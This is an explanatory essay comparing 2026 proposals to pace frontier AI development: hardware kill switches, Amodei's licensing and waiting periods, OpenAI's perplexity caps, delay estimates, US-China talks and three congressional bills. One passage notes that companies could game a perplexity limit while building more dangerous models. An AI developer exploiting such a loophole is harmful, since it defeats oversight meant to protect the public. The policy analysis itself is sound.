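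That last feature addresses Patel's concern better than any definition could, because officials would have to stop everyone and so couldn't punish one company or spare their own army. But any one of the signing bodies could switch off most of the world's AI, including the AI that hospitals had come to depend on, by refusing to sign. Each body would therefore be a target for blackmail. Chips already in use don't have the feature, and China would have to build it into Huawei's chips.

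### Rules that officials can't bend

Amodei's plan gives the most power to a single national government. Lifland (2026) quotes its main provisions in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The government could block a model's training, use inside the company, or release if the model posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". A "well-defined administrative process" would guard against arbitrary and secret decisions. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model and admit licensed testers and evaluators.

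In *AI: Pacing 2.0*, a summary of the same plan, Parekh (2026) calls this "something close to a license to train" and finds it odd that such a far-reaching idea got so little attention. He lists national security among the risks testers would look for. It was not one of Amodei's four risks in June, and Patel included it among the terms that a government could make mean anything.

In September, Amodei suggested two ways to slow companies down. A government could cap the compute they use to improve their models, or it could block models that reached a certain capability without good enough safeguards. He now prefers the second, because it rewards companies for making models safer. Lifland prefers the cap, at least for now.

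The choice between capping compute and requiring adequate safeguards greatly affects how easily a government could abuse its power. Inspectors can measure compute, and two honest inspectors will get about the same answer, so a president would struggle to use a cap against a company for criticising him. But a cap is crude, since it slows careful companies as much as reckless ones. A rule requiring adequate safeguards is better aimed at danger but easier to misuse, because judging safeguards takes expertise and opinion. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid disputed decisions given how primitive risk assessment still is, though he would rather governments made them than companies.

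Amodei's waiting period falls somewhere in between. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. The days are easy to count, but it is harder to decide whether a model is "significantly" more capable. The agency could also lengthen the wait substantially.

He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him on both. State laws would be useful if the federal government did too little, but they wouldn't help a company it had blocked unfairly, because states can't lift federal restrictions. Lawsuits spread power more widely, because judges and juries decide them and no official has to give permission in advance. But a court can act only after the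 harm, and a company that caused a very large disaster couldn't pay for it.

OpenAI's plan gives governments no role, as Parekh observes, and so avoids abuse by them. Altman and Brockman want to limit how far AI may exceed people's abilities, with the limits rising as companies prove their safeguards. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a bit harsh, because the plan includes a number that outsiders could check.

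The number is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, then

perplexity = e^(average of −ln *p*)

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree not to go below certain levels of perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right word a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4.

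Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures in reply and welcomed the idea of a shared measure. But perplexity covers only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, models learn to write code and solve scientific problems by trying things and getting rewards. Kaplan warns that a limit on perplexity would miss those gains, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them to do more reinforcement learning. A company could therefore comply with the limit and still build a much more dangerous model.

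### Would the gentler plans buy enough time?

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before AI reaches a critical level, but his waiting period would probably gain much less. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project and finds that the 60-day version delays superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day version by 37 days. During the wait, researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

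On those figures, each day of waiting delays superintelligence by about two days. Delaying it by a full year would mean waiting roughly six months per model, or longer, since each extra day of waiting seems to add less delay. Lifland's estimates are similar. He also calculates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of training will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. These results come from one model of a process nobody has seen before, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but an error of a factor of ten would be surprising.

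Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei has offered to slow to 85. Lifland also wants to stop. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he would pause as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. If China refused, he would have America resume development and go as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

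The plans that give governments little power delay AI by weeks or months, while those that might delay it by years need China's agreement and a lot of inspection. Someone who expects alignment to take one more year of hard work can reasonably choose Amodei's plan, or even OpenAI's, but someone who expects it to take ten years has to accept something like MIRI's treaty and the danger that comes with it.

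### Getting China to agree

Even a treaty with excellent inspectors needs both America and China to sign. Salib and his co-author Simon Goldstein argue that America should be ready to threaten to slow China's progress, so that China has more to gain from a deal in which both slow down. The obvious way to do that is to restrict China's access to chips. But if America already restricts chips as tightly as it can, it has little left to threaten. It could offer to relax the restrictions instead, but that would give up the advantage in compute that lets it slow down without falling behind.

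Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, proposes keeping safety talks completely separate from the economic contest. Chinese state media already suspected that such talks were another attempt at containment, and a threat to throttle China would seem to confirm this. She wants each side to learn what the other fears and how it is addressing those fears, so that suspicion doesn't become an excuse for recklessness.

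Two countries can share warnings about accidents without bargaining, because both benefit at once. A limit on AI research requires each to give something up, and it is hard to see why either would accept one without getting something in return. Sharing warnings, the more modest approach, has done better so far. Before Trump met Xi Jinping in September, Campbell (2026) judged in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement was unlikely but thought narrower cooperation possible. The White House then took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The hotline won't lead to a world state, but it won't slow AI development either.

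### The bills in Congress

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Even so, members of Congress have put forward three similar major proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but a bill would still need Trump's signature.

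All three put the power in a civilian department, which gives some protection against the military takeover that Larry Page feared, but less against a president, who commands both the Commerce Department and the army. A company that had a model blocked because of a political grudge could go to court, but courts are slow. Anthropic waited almost six months for a judge to decide that its designation in California was unlawful, and in that time a blocked company could permanently lose its place among the leaders. Any power to block models therefore needs an appeal process that takes days or weeks.

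An expiry date on a regulator's powers would help too, although such dates have a mixed record. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed a law that the National Security Agency secretly used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. That part of the law had an expiry date, but Congress kept renewing it. The deadline didn't force a real debate until 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the programme, when Congress ended the bulk collection. If an AI regulator had to publish every decision to block a model, with its reasons, voters could judge whether its powers should be renewed without waiting for a leak.
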